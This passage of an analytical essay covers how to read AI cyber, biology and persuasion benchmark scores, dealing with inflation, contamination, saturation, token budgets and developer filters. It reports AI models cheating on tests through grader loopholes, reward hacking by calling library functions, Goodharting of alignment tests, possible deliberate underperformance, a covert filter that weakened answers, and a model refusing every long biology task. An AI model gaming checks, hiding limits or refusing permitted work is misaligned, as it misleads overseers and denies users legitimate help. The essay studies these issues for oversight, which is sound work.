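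The subtraction is only reliable if the two tests are about equally hard, because a percentage point represents a different amount of improvement at different places on the scale. Odds make this easier to see. When a model's score rises from 40% to 70%, its odds of solving a task rise from 2:3 to 7:3, a factor of 3.5. If a real improvement multiplies the odds by the same factor on every test (a common simplification), we can calculate the score to expect on the fresh test when there is no inflation.

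| Test | Older model | Newer model | Gain | Newer model expected without inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known test | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 70% |
| Fresh test, similar difficulty | 35% | 47% | 12 points | 65% |
| Fresh test, much harder | 5% | 17% | 12 points | 16% |

On the fresh test of similar difficulty, the newer model scores 18 points lower than a real improvement would have produced, so inflation is a good explanation. On the much harder test, the subtraction also gives 18 points, but the newer model did slightly better than expected, with no sign of inflation. A watcher who looked only at the gains would treat the two cases the same.

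The older model's scores are a fair guide to difficulty only if that model had not seen the known test. If it had, its 40% is too high, and the fresh test will look harder than it is. A model trained before the known test existed would be a better measure of difficulty, and so would the time human experts need for each task.

Chance can also affect the scores, because fresh tests take a lot of work to write and so tend to be short. If each test in this example has 200 tasks and we treat the four scores as independent, the 95% interval around the 18 points runs from about 5 to 31. Inflation is then likely, but its size is very uncertain. Comparing the models task by task usually narrows the interval, since both attempt the same tasks.

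Other differences between the tests could also create a gap or hide one. The fresh test may cover a different mix of skills, for example if the known test is mostly cryptography and the fresh one is mostly websites. Broken tasks in the fresh test would limit its gain and make inflation look larger. If its writers adapted tasks from public material, some may have leaked as well, which would make inflation look smaller. A saturated known test can also hide inflation, because its scores have little room to rise.

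Changes in how people run a test can matter as much as its content. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists better prompts, stronger tools and updated graders among the reasons that scores rise without memorisation. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model works on the tasks, in February 2026. Anyone comparing scores from before and after that change would need to re-run the older model. Better tools can make a model more useful to an attacker, so such a gain may support the direct claim about cyber danger, but the model itself has not necessarily improved.

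A model may cheat on a fresh, private test by exploiting a flaw in its software, just as it would on a public one, and the gains on both would then be too large. The watcher therefore needs to read transcripts from both tests, close any loopholes the model used, and rerun the affected tasks. Counting each cheated pass as a failure would repeat the overcorrection in the Cybench results.

When no fresh test exists, *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) recommends rewriting, altering or deleting parts of the known test's items and checking whether the gain remains. A model that has the ability should handle new wording better than one that has memorised the old wording. This takes less work than writing a new test but gives weaker evidence, because a model trained heavily on one style of task may also do well on rewritten versions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution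 of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a comparison across benchmarks meant to detect scores that became inflated after a test's release. This method needs no new tasks, but a developer's real specialisation in one skill could produce a pattern much like inflation.

### What a developer can check from inside

Developers can look for contamination more directly because they have the training data. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company did this for SWE-bench. Another Claude model compared each of Mythos Preview's fixes with the original fix and estimated the probability that Mythos Preview had memorised it, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. *Section 6*, a companion summary, reports that the gains remained at every threshold for excluding suspicious answers. Anthropic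 left out another test, MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination. The SWE-bench result is fair evidence that memorised fixes do not explain Mythos Preview's lead, but it does not address the test's broken tasks.

Anthropic has also published a check for "Goodharting", its term for a model learning to do well on an evaluation in a narrow way that does not reflect its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Mythos Preview, applies this check to alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Anthropic used canary strings, distinctive markers inside test files, to keep public alignment tests out of the training data, and it did not build copies or near-copies of its alignment tests for training. The same precautions would suit cyber tests. Anthropic also recognised that repeatedly adjusting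 a model against a test can cause Goodharting even if the test never leaks into the training data.

When Anthropic finds bad behaviour, it builds a small, fixed test that reproduces the problem and uses it to compare possible remedies. It draws the training data for the remedy from different situations. Anthropic keeps its main audits and monitors out of this process and uses them as a held-out test. This is close to the comparison between known and fresh tests, except that one company runs all of it.

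Because of a technical error, the code that calculates rewards had access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. This can teach a model to change what it writes in that reasoning, and Anthropic was unsure how far it had done so. Anthropic still judged the risk that Mythos Preview had "Goodharted" its alignment tests to be low. That seems reasonable given the precautions, but it is a judgment about how Anthropic trained the model, not a measurement of how much the scores were inflated. Outsiders cannot fully check it because the public version omits some details. Even a clean set of tests had missed something important, since the most concerning behaviour in early trials appeared during complex use inside the company and not in the evaluation suite.

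## Checking whether heavy training on code moved the domain early

If a rise in the cyber score also appears on a fresh test, the skill is real. The watcher still needs to know whether the model improved across domains or heavy training on code moved cyber ahead of the others. The main reason to suspect that cyber moved ahead is that one training method works best where a program can check the answer.

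### Training on tasks that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is training by trial and error on tasks whose success a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, games and factual questions with answers in a database as suitable areas. For code, the training goes roughly like this:

1. The developer takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and gives it a task, such as a bug to fix.
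2. The model makes several separate attempts.
3. A program runs a set of tests on each attempt and returns a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that the steps in its successful attempts become more likely and the steps in its failed attempts become less likely.
5. The process repeats over a large collection of tasks.

The software is trying to make this quantity as large as possible:

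average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance measures how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved from their starting values. The developer chooses β, which sets the penalty for this movement, so that the model doesn't lose its other abilities during reward training.

A common version of step 4 compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task, so the method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. This is one way that coding skill can lead to cyber skill, because a model that codes well enough to build an occasional working attack produces successes that training can reward.

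Checking an answer with a program costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. The check also "can't be flattered", as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it. The usual alternative is a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgments how to score answers. It only approximates those judgments, and the model in training can find and exploit the reward model's errors. Developers still use reward models for open-ended helpfulness, because no program can check most of it.

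Programs can check cyber work about as well as they can check ordinary code. Many serious software flaws are memory errors, which a tool called AddressSanitizer detects reliably. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers used it to check the flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser, all 112 reports were genuine. A program can also grade a complete attack. ExploitBench, a test built on 41 old flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, divides an attack into 16 capabilities and checks each one without a human or AI judge. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that ExploitBench repeats the harder checks with memory rearranged, so a model can't pass by copying in an address that happened to work.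 A developer could use the same kind of check as a reward in training.

A developer can run thousands of attempted cyberattacks overnight on rented computers, but it can't test biology protocols or persuasion that way. To learn whether a protocol works, somebody has to carry it out in a laboratory, which takes materials, trained people and often days or weeks. Testing persuasion requires people whose opinions can change, and the same argument may persuade one person and annoy another.

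Program checks have gaps too. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that were supposed to write their own low-level code for graphics chips but instead called ready-made library functions, which passed the tests. Training on checkable tasks can therefore inflate scores as well as build skill, so the comparison with a fresh test comes first.

The advantage of code may also shrink. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) replaces the program with a judge model, which decides whether an answer meets each criterion on a list. The reward is the weighted sum of these verdicts, a scoring method taken from HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. The paper finds that this training is robust to the judge's mistakes. A developer could use the same approach to train a model on written laboratory plans. But the study measured its judge against a better judge, and it acknowledges that both could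 be wrong even when they agree, which in biology can only be checked by doing the experiment.

### The jump in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited access to selected partners because of its cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. The version partners received was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

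Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.6 turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a rerun of the same experiment.

Epoch AI saw a clear jump in building exploits, which is only part of the cyber domain, but was less sure of one in finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to people hunting for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

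Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model in these skills, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. An improvement that helps a model repair a flaw also helps it exploit one.

The rival explanation is that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly on cyberattacks. This is speculation from outside the company, but the reasoning is sensible. It is easy to check whether an attack has worked, and there is a vast supply of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic could also have made training tasks from the practice environments it already used for coding agents and the cyber tests it had built for safety purposes. The model's gains fit this explanation too, since they were largest in cyber, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas.

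However, a leap in exploits is weaker evidence of special training than it looks, because an exploit only works if many steps succeed in a row. If an exploit took ten steps, a model that got each step right 70% of the time would complete 3% of its attempts, while one that got each step right 90% of the time would complete 35%, about twelve times as many. A moderate general improvement could therefore produce a jump like the one in Firefox without any training on attacks.

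The word "explicitly" also leaves some room. Finding the cause of a crash and fixing a security bug are ordinary programming tasks, and a developer could train on thousands of them without considering it cyber training. The two explanations still lead to different expectations:

| | General improvement | Direct training on cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's other scores | Large gains wherever code, reasoning or long independent work matters | Much smaller gains outside cyber |
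| Other risk domains | Danger rises where it depends on those same skills | Little change until a developer trains for them |
| Other developers | They catch up when their models reach similar general capability | They catch up once they build similar practice tasks, even with an existing base model |

If direct training on code caused the jump in cyber scores, the fact that biology scores haven't jumped yet is only mildly reassuring. A developer that found a good way to check a model's work on biology tasks could produce a similar jump there, with no warning from cyber scores.

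Mythos Preview's other scores suggest that general improvement explains at least part of its lead in cyber. The model's system card (Anthropic, 2026) describes a striking leap over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one general score, argues that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in the two months between these models. If Opus 4.6 was on trend, Mythos Preview's general capability is at least four months ahead of trend. Subtracting four months from the seven-month lead in cyber leaves about three months to be explained by something specific to cyber.

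This subtraction is rough. It compares Anthropic's progress since its own previous model with a trend across all developers, and the interval around the cyber lead is so wide that the remainder could be anything from zero to nine months. General improvement probably explains a large part of the jump, so a watcher who attributed the whole seven months to training emphasis would underestimate how far other abilities had moved. But nobody outside Anthropic knows enough to rule out that emphasis contributed.

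### What an open model adds

A forecast made soon after the April announcement was based on the direct-training explanation. If Mythos Preview's cyber skill came mainly from a set of practice tasks, other developers could build their own, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would probably match that skill within a year.

Six months after the release of Mythos Preview, an open-weight model was close to matching it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 16, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the publication date puts that point close to the release of Mythos Preview, but counting back from GLM-5.3's own release in August puts it in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The estimate alone therefore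 doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview.

Direct comparisons of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are mixed. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. On ExploitGym, a larger set of known flaws, Z.ai reports 105 successes in two hours for GLM-5.3, while Cheng and colleagues report 157 for Mythos Preview, though the two counts come from slightly different versions of the test. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, goes further and puts GLM-5.3 over the Mythos threshold by all measures, which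 the ExploitGym figures don't support. Still, most of the forecast came true in about four months, although it allowed a year.

Its success is surprisingly weak evidence about why Mythos Preview jumped. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at this level would become widely available within 6 to 12 months, though their company holds the opposite view of the cause. Open models also tend to catch up in everything. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed closed models on the general index by an average of four months since January 2026. If cyber skill followed general capability, an open model at Mythos Preview's level would have been expected in August anyway.

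Open-weight models seem to lag slightly further behind the frontier in cyber than they do in general. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 (GLM-5.3's predecessor) and another Chinese model, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A longer lag in cyber would fit with closed developers giving cyber or code more emphasis. But the cyber and general estimates overlap and use different tests, so this is weak evidence at best.

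How Z.ai built GLM-5.3 is more informative than its release date. According to *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the model, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Comparing the two versions is therefore close to an experiment on post-training, because the model's size and pretraining text stayed the same. The last column below shows how much the odds of success grew.

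| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Work through a command line | 4.6% | 28.3% | 8.2 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Building working exploits | 3.3% | 12.1% | 4.0 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% | 2.4 |
| CyberGym | Triggering known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Hard academic questions | 54.7% | 62.5% | 1.4 |

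Exploit building improved by a multiple between those of the two coding tests. CyberGym is close to saturation, so its small multiple means little. Scores on the academic exam improved much less. None of these tests measures danger in biology, but the academic exam comes closest to measuring broad scientific knowledge. Someone who expected it to match the fourfold rise in exploit building would have greatly overestimated its improvement.

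GLM-5.3 also suggests that the two explanations can both be partly true. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Yet *GLM-5.3* says the model's cyber skill grew faster than the company had expected, with the largest gains in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Direct training on one cyber skill seems to have improved a neighbouring one. This shows that post-training alone can greatly improve cyber skill in a short time, though it doesn't show what Anthropic did in April.

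### Comparing a domain with general progress

Watchers rarely get two versions of a model that share a base. A more widely available check is to compare a model's score in one domain with its score overall. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to do this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

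C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope, a, determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, models with capabilities of 150, 160 and 170 would score 50%, 73% and 88%, respectively.

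For the general index, Epoch AI estimates these numbers from all its benchmarks. For a domain index, such as mathematics, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope as they are, and looks for the value of C that best fits the model's results on the mathematics benchmarks alone. The watcher then subtracts:

domain lead = domain score − general score

Suppose a model has a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155. It does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, so its lead is five points. On the invented benchmark above, it gets 73%, while a typical model with its general score would get 62%.

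A small lead is weak evidence, because Epoch AI calculates a domain score from as few as two benchmarks and each score has its own uncertainty interval. The mathematics benchmarks also count towards the general score, so a model that is unusually good at mathematics raises both scores, which makes its lead look a little too small. This mostly doesn't affect cyber, because the general index contains almost no cyber tests. Epoch AI built the cyber index by adding 34 cyber tests in a separate calculation.

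Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Claude models have scored above their general level in software engineering in most generations, and below it in mathematics. This is consistent with the Claude pattern in Burnham's component analysis and with Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Someone who judged Claude's mathematics by its software scores would have overestimated it. The gap in mathematics may be closing, though, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored within one point of their general level there. The watcher should recalculate any correction for each new model, because one based on last year's software lead can be out of date.

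The most useful sign is a change in how far a developer's models score above their general level in cyber. If the gap has usually been two points and the next model's is nine, about seven points of the rise are probably specific to cyber. The watcher should then use the general score to predict other risks, and keep the full cyber score for judging the risk of cyberattacks.

### An emphasis that every developer shares

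The domain lead has a serious limitation because it compares models with each other. It can show that one developer emphasises code more than the rest, but not that all of them do. Epoch AI cautions that the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, and warns against using it to compare long-term progress between domains.

Suppose an old model has a general score of 130 and a new one has 150. If coding ability has also risen by 20 points between them, they will score 27% and 73% on a coding benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. If every developer has trained heavily on code and coding ability has risen by 40 points instead, they will score 12% and 88% on the same benchmark.

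| | Old model | New model | Fitted slope | New model's coding score | Domain lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding rises with everything else | 27% | 73% | 0.1 | 150 | 0 |
| Coding rises twice as fast everywhere | 12% | 88% | 0.2 | 150 | 0 |

The calculation uses only the benchmark scores, so doubling the benchmark's slope can account for the faster rise equally well, which leaves no lead to detect. The calculation gives a domain lead of zero in both rows, even though coding has moved 20 points further than other abilities.

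So a domain lead of zero means that the developer emphasises the domain about as much as its competitors do, which may still be a lot. The same problem affects Mythos Preview's seven months, because the trend it beat came from models whose developers were already training heavily on code. Those months measure only the gain beyond whatever lead cyber already had. One-off jumps still show up, as does a single family of models moving from below its general level to above it.

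Measuring tasks by the time a human expert needs to do them avoids the problem, because that scale doesn't depend on other models. By recent estimates, the length of the cyber and software engineering tasks that models can complete has doubled every four to five months. If the length for biology planning tasks, timed in the same way, doubled only every ten months, the difference would reveal an emphasis on code that all developers share. The comparison would still depend on choosing representative tasks in each field, and there is no obvious way to time persuasion like this.

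### Biology and persuasion

Biology shows why it matters whether somebody can check the work. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, a frontier model multiplied novices' odds of writing a feasible virus protocol by 4.7, whereas the 153-person laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant effect. The success rate rose by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the novices with only the internet had succeeded, for example, 54% of those with the model would have, which is still a large effect.

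A judge model can mark a written protocol against a list of criteria, much as the Institute's AI graders did. Pipetting accurately, keeping cells alive and noticing that a culture looks wrong are much harder to reward. If training on checkable tasks drives progress, we would expect models to improve at the written part of biology before the practical part, and the two results suggest this.

The studies don't prove it, because they used different tasks and different people, and a trial of this size can miss a useful effect. If the organisers had split the participants evenly and 10% of one group had finished, about 22% of the other group would have had to finish for the difference to be significant, so even a doubling could have gone undetected. The models are also well over a year old, so the trial is weak evidence about how much current ones can help a novice.

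Mythos Preview's results allow a comparison of biology and cyber within one model. In Anthropic's trial of virology protocols, people using it made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.5 for people using Opus 4.6 and 11.6 for people with only the internet. Experts who assessed its help with new chemical or biological weapons found that it over-engineered its plans and was poor at telling feasible ones from infeasible ones, and Anthropic concluded that it remained below the threshold for that risk. Its performance in biology therefore improved, but without the sharp jump Anthropic saw in exploits. However, a third fewer errors and ninety times as many exploits are not on the same scale, and the second figure is exaggerated because an exploit takes a chain of steps. The safe conclusion is that Mythos Preview crossed a line in cyber but not the equivalent line in biology.

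There is less evidence on persuasion. A developer that wanted to train a model to persuade using verifiable rewards would first need a score to reward, and the nine published tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared don't agree on which models are persuasive. A judge model could replace the human audience, but then the model in training would learn to persuade the judge, including by exploiting weaknesses that people don't share.

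Persuasion may instead grow through training on human preferences, which rewards answers that people like. Likeability and persuasiveness are different, but they plausibly overlap. If so, persuasion could rise while developers work on chat products and stay flat while they work on code, regardless of the cyber score. This is conjecture, and the evidence so far gives no good reason to treat a code-driven rise in the cyber score as a warning about persuasion.

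### How coding skill could raise other risks later

So far, training emphasis has counted against the cross-domain claim. The best counterargument is that coding differs from other specialisms because AI developers do much of their research by writing code. Better coding models could speed up the research that improves the next generation of models. Those models would be better at everything, including biology. Karnofsky's list of tripwires reflects this idea by using AI research as a proxy for research in general.

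In the earlier slope model, skill specific to code today (E) would later become general capability (G). The cyber score would then be a poor guide to present danger in biology but a better guide to danger there a year or two ahead.

The size of this effect depends on how much of research is coding. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four of them spent writing code, and AI makes that part five times as fast. The project now takes 6.8 weeks. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take six weeks, because choosing experiments, waiting for training runs and interpreting results would take as long as before. The speed-up from coding skill is therefore limited unless models also take over the rest of the work.

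*GLM-5.3* reports a score of 39.8 on PostTrainBench, where a model has to improve another model through further training, up from 31.7 for GLM-5.2. Training that greatly improved coding and exploit building thus came with a real but modest gain on a task much closer to AI research. From this small piece of evidence, coding skill seems to carry over to AI research, but much less than it does to cyber.

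The counterargument needs its own prediction, to be checked later than a claim about present danger. If coding gains are speeding up AI research, the general index should begin to climb faster in the months after a jump in coding, and biology scores should follow. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asks whether Mythos Preview was the start of a faster trend or a single leap. One model isn't enough to tell, but several later ones could be. If code and cyber scores rise while the general index keeps its old pace, that is a reason to prepare biological safeguards earlier than planned, but not yet to report that biological danger has risen.

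## Ruling out ordinary causes of a low or flat score

Four ordinary causes can keep a score low or flat while a model's ability grows, making the model look safer than it is. The model may already score near the test's maximum, the testers may have used an older version of the model, they may have given it too few resources, or the developer's filters may have blocked its answers. Anyone monitoring the scores should rule out all four before suspecting that the model is holding back on purpose.

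### A test with no room left

Saturation is usually the quickest cause to check. Mythos Preview solved every task Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic then stopped running Cybench because it no longer showed changes in ability, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

The highest achievable score on a test can also be well below 100%, as it was on SWE-bench Verified because of its broken tasks. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its 898 flaws allow the kind of attack that counts as a success, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the highest possible score. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the flaws, but about 27% of those a model could probably exploit.

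Anthropic's results for three of its models show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering a known flaw | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: share of attack capabilities reached | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Firefox: complete working exploits | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz: finding a flaw and using it to write to memory | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |

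From Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, scores rose by less than six points on CyberGym and by almost 80 points on the Firefox test. Someone watching only CyberGym might conclude that progress had nearly stopped. Mythos 5 crashed the target program in 99.4% of CyberGym tasks, but a crash counts only if it comes from the flaw that the task describes. Epoch AI suspects that the instructions don't make this clear enough, and considers the test essentially saturated.

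Saturation probably doesn't explain the tiny gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, because both models failed on about two-thirds of the targets. Either few of the remaining targets contain a serious flaw, or Mythos 5 is hardly better than Mythos Preview at this kind of work.

Saturated tests also hid Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5. Many of the tests people first used to compare them were nearly saturated, so the two models looked about equal. The lead became obvious on newer tests such as ExploitBench, where GPT-5.5 reached 34% of the capabilities, about half of Mythos Preview's share.

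When a test is saturated, the top models bunch together just below the highest possible score but separate on a harder test. Sometimes no harder test exists. In June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so flat scores would have been weak evidence that models had stopped improving at it.

### An older version under the same name

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and outside testers sometimes receive an early one. Epoch AI found that some comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 had used an early internal checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, so those comparisons did not show its lead over GPT-5.5.

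AISI tested both versions on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the earlier checkpoint solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint solved it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also solved "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint never completed that range.

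Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If two models each succeed 45% of the time, their scores over ten attempts will differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons. But the newer checkpoint improved on both ranges and is also well ahead on Epoch AI's wider collection of tests, so the improvement is probably real.

The earlier checkpoint failed on "Cooling Tower" when it got stuck in the parts of the range that contain ordinary office systems, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment. A watcher should find out where failed attempts stopped before deciding which ability was missing.

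Two different scores for the same model name under the same test conditions are a sign of a version problem. If only one score exists, the watcher has to ask which checkpoint produced it. For example, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5 for some of its biology trials. It expected the final model to have similar abilities but did not compare the two versions directly.

### Too small a budget or too little help

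Testers limit how many tokens a model can use on each task, which controls costs and makes results comparable. Until late 2025 these limits rarely changed the result, because most models soon stopped making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this is no longer true. AISI and Irregular, a company that also tests models' cyber skills, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token limit. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

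In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ starting rate + (gain per doubling × number of doublings)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Suppose a tripwire is set at 20%. Testers who allow 2 million tokens will report that the model is far below the tripwire. The model would score about 17.5% with 10 million tokens and would be well past the tripwire with 50 million.

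Larger budgets are affordable for a decision of this importance. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, so 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000. Irregular suggests finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, including spending on failures. That is a sensible way to estimate the price of an attack, but the resulting budget may be too low for testing a tripwire, since a well-funded attacker could pay more.

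A fixed token limit can also flatten a trend. The UK AI Security Institute keeps its cap at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but newer models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do. The cap therefore hides more of the newer models' ability, and measured progress may be slower than actual progress.

The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI counts one of its cyber ranges as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, while AISI reports the average result of single attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16.

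Poor tools can lower or flatten a score, just as a small budget can. For its longer runs, AISI added a tool that condenses a model's record of its work so that more of it fits into the limited text the model can read at once. ExploitBench includes an option to prompt a model to continue if it stops early. This raised Mythos 5's average only from 10.44 to 10.75 of the 16 capabilities, so stopping early was not its main problem.

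Weak elicitation shows up as a success rate that is still climbing when the token budget runs out, or that jumps when testers improve the tools. On AISI's cyber ranges, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so its scores there were lower bounds on its ability. If success levels off long before the limit and better tools don't help, the score is probably close to what the model can do. AISI notes that success on some software tasks may level off this way, and that nobody yet knows whether larger budgets help as much outside cyber.

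### Filters set by the developer

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted partners, but adds filters. These are separate AI systems that look for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development, as well as attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into another model. When a filter catches a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. This makes the public model hardest to measure in cyber, biology and AI research, which are also the domains people most want to watch.

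Anthropic added the cyber and biology filters because it believed that Fable 5 could give attackers help in those areas that they could not find elsewhere. It made these filters broad so that it could release the model sooner. It added the filter on AI development to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without adequate safeguards.

Fable 5's filters trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a cyber test consists almost entirely of the requests they are meant to catch. They flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench. With the filters off, the underlying model reaches 78% of the capabilities on that test. When Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests, Fable 5 does about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8, which reaches 40% on ExploitBench. When Anthropic blocked flagged requests without having another model answer them, Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber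 tests.

At launch, the filter on AI development was also hidden from users. Instead of switching to another model, it weakened Fable 5's answers, for example by changing the user's prompt. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the angry reaction from researchers and developers. Critics felt that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. The secrecy also meant that if Fable 5 did badly on a test of AI research, an outside evaluator could not tell whether it lacked the ability or Anthropic had prevented it from using that ability.

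Anthropic estimated that the hidden filter would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but this shouldn't reassure an evaluator much, because a test of frontier AI development could consist largely of requests from that 0.03%. Anthropic's better argument was that a visible filter has to be broader, and so blocks more harmless requests, because people can probe it for gaps. Even so, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed the policy within 48 hours, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Flagged requests about AI development now go visibly to an Opus model.

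Evaluators can now detect a block, but they still don't know how Fable 5 would have done without it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how testers scored the flagged questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions. When the testing company Vals AI counted those questions as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

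When filters flag some of a test's tasks, neither letting older models help with those tasks nor counting them as failures reveals a model's underlying ability. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the updated model scored 22.90% on SRE Bench with help from older models on flagged tasks, and 10.69% when those tasks counted as failures. The older models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks, so Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 it handled alone. Without filters, it could have scored anywhere from 11%, if it failed all 195 flagged tasks, to 85%, if it passed them all. Its 42% success rate on the other 67 tasks doesn't establish where in that range it would have scored, because those tasks may be easier or harder than the flagged ones.

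The filters also change over time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a new cyber filter, introduced at the end of June, flags harmless coding requests more often. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced biology-related switches to another model by about 85% in the company's tests. Scores for Fable 5 could therefore rise or fall with no change in the model. Professional biology research remained largely off limits, and in September LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused every long biology task in LatchBio's tests.

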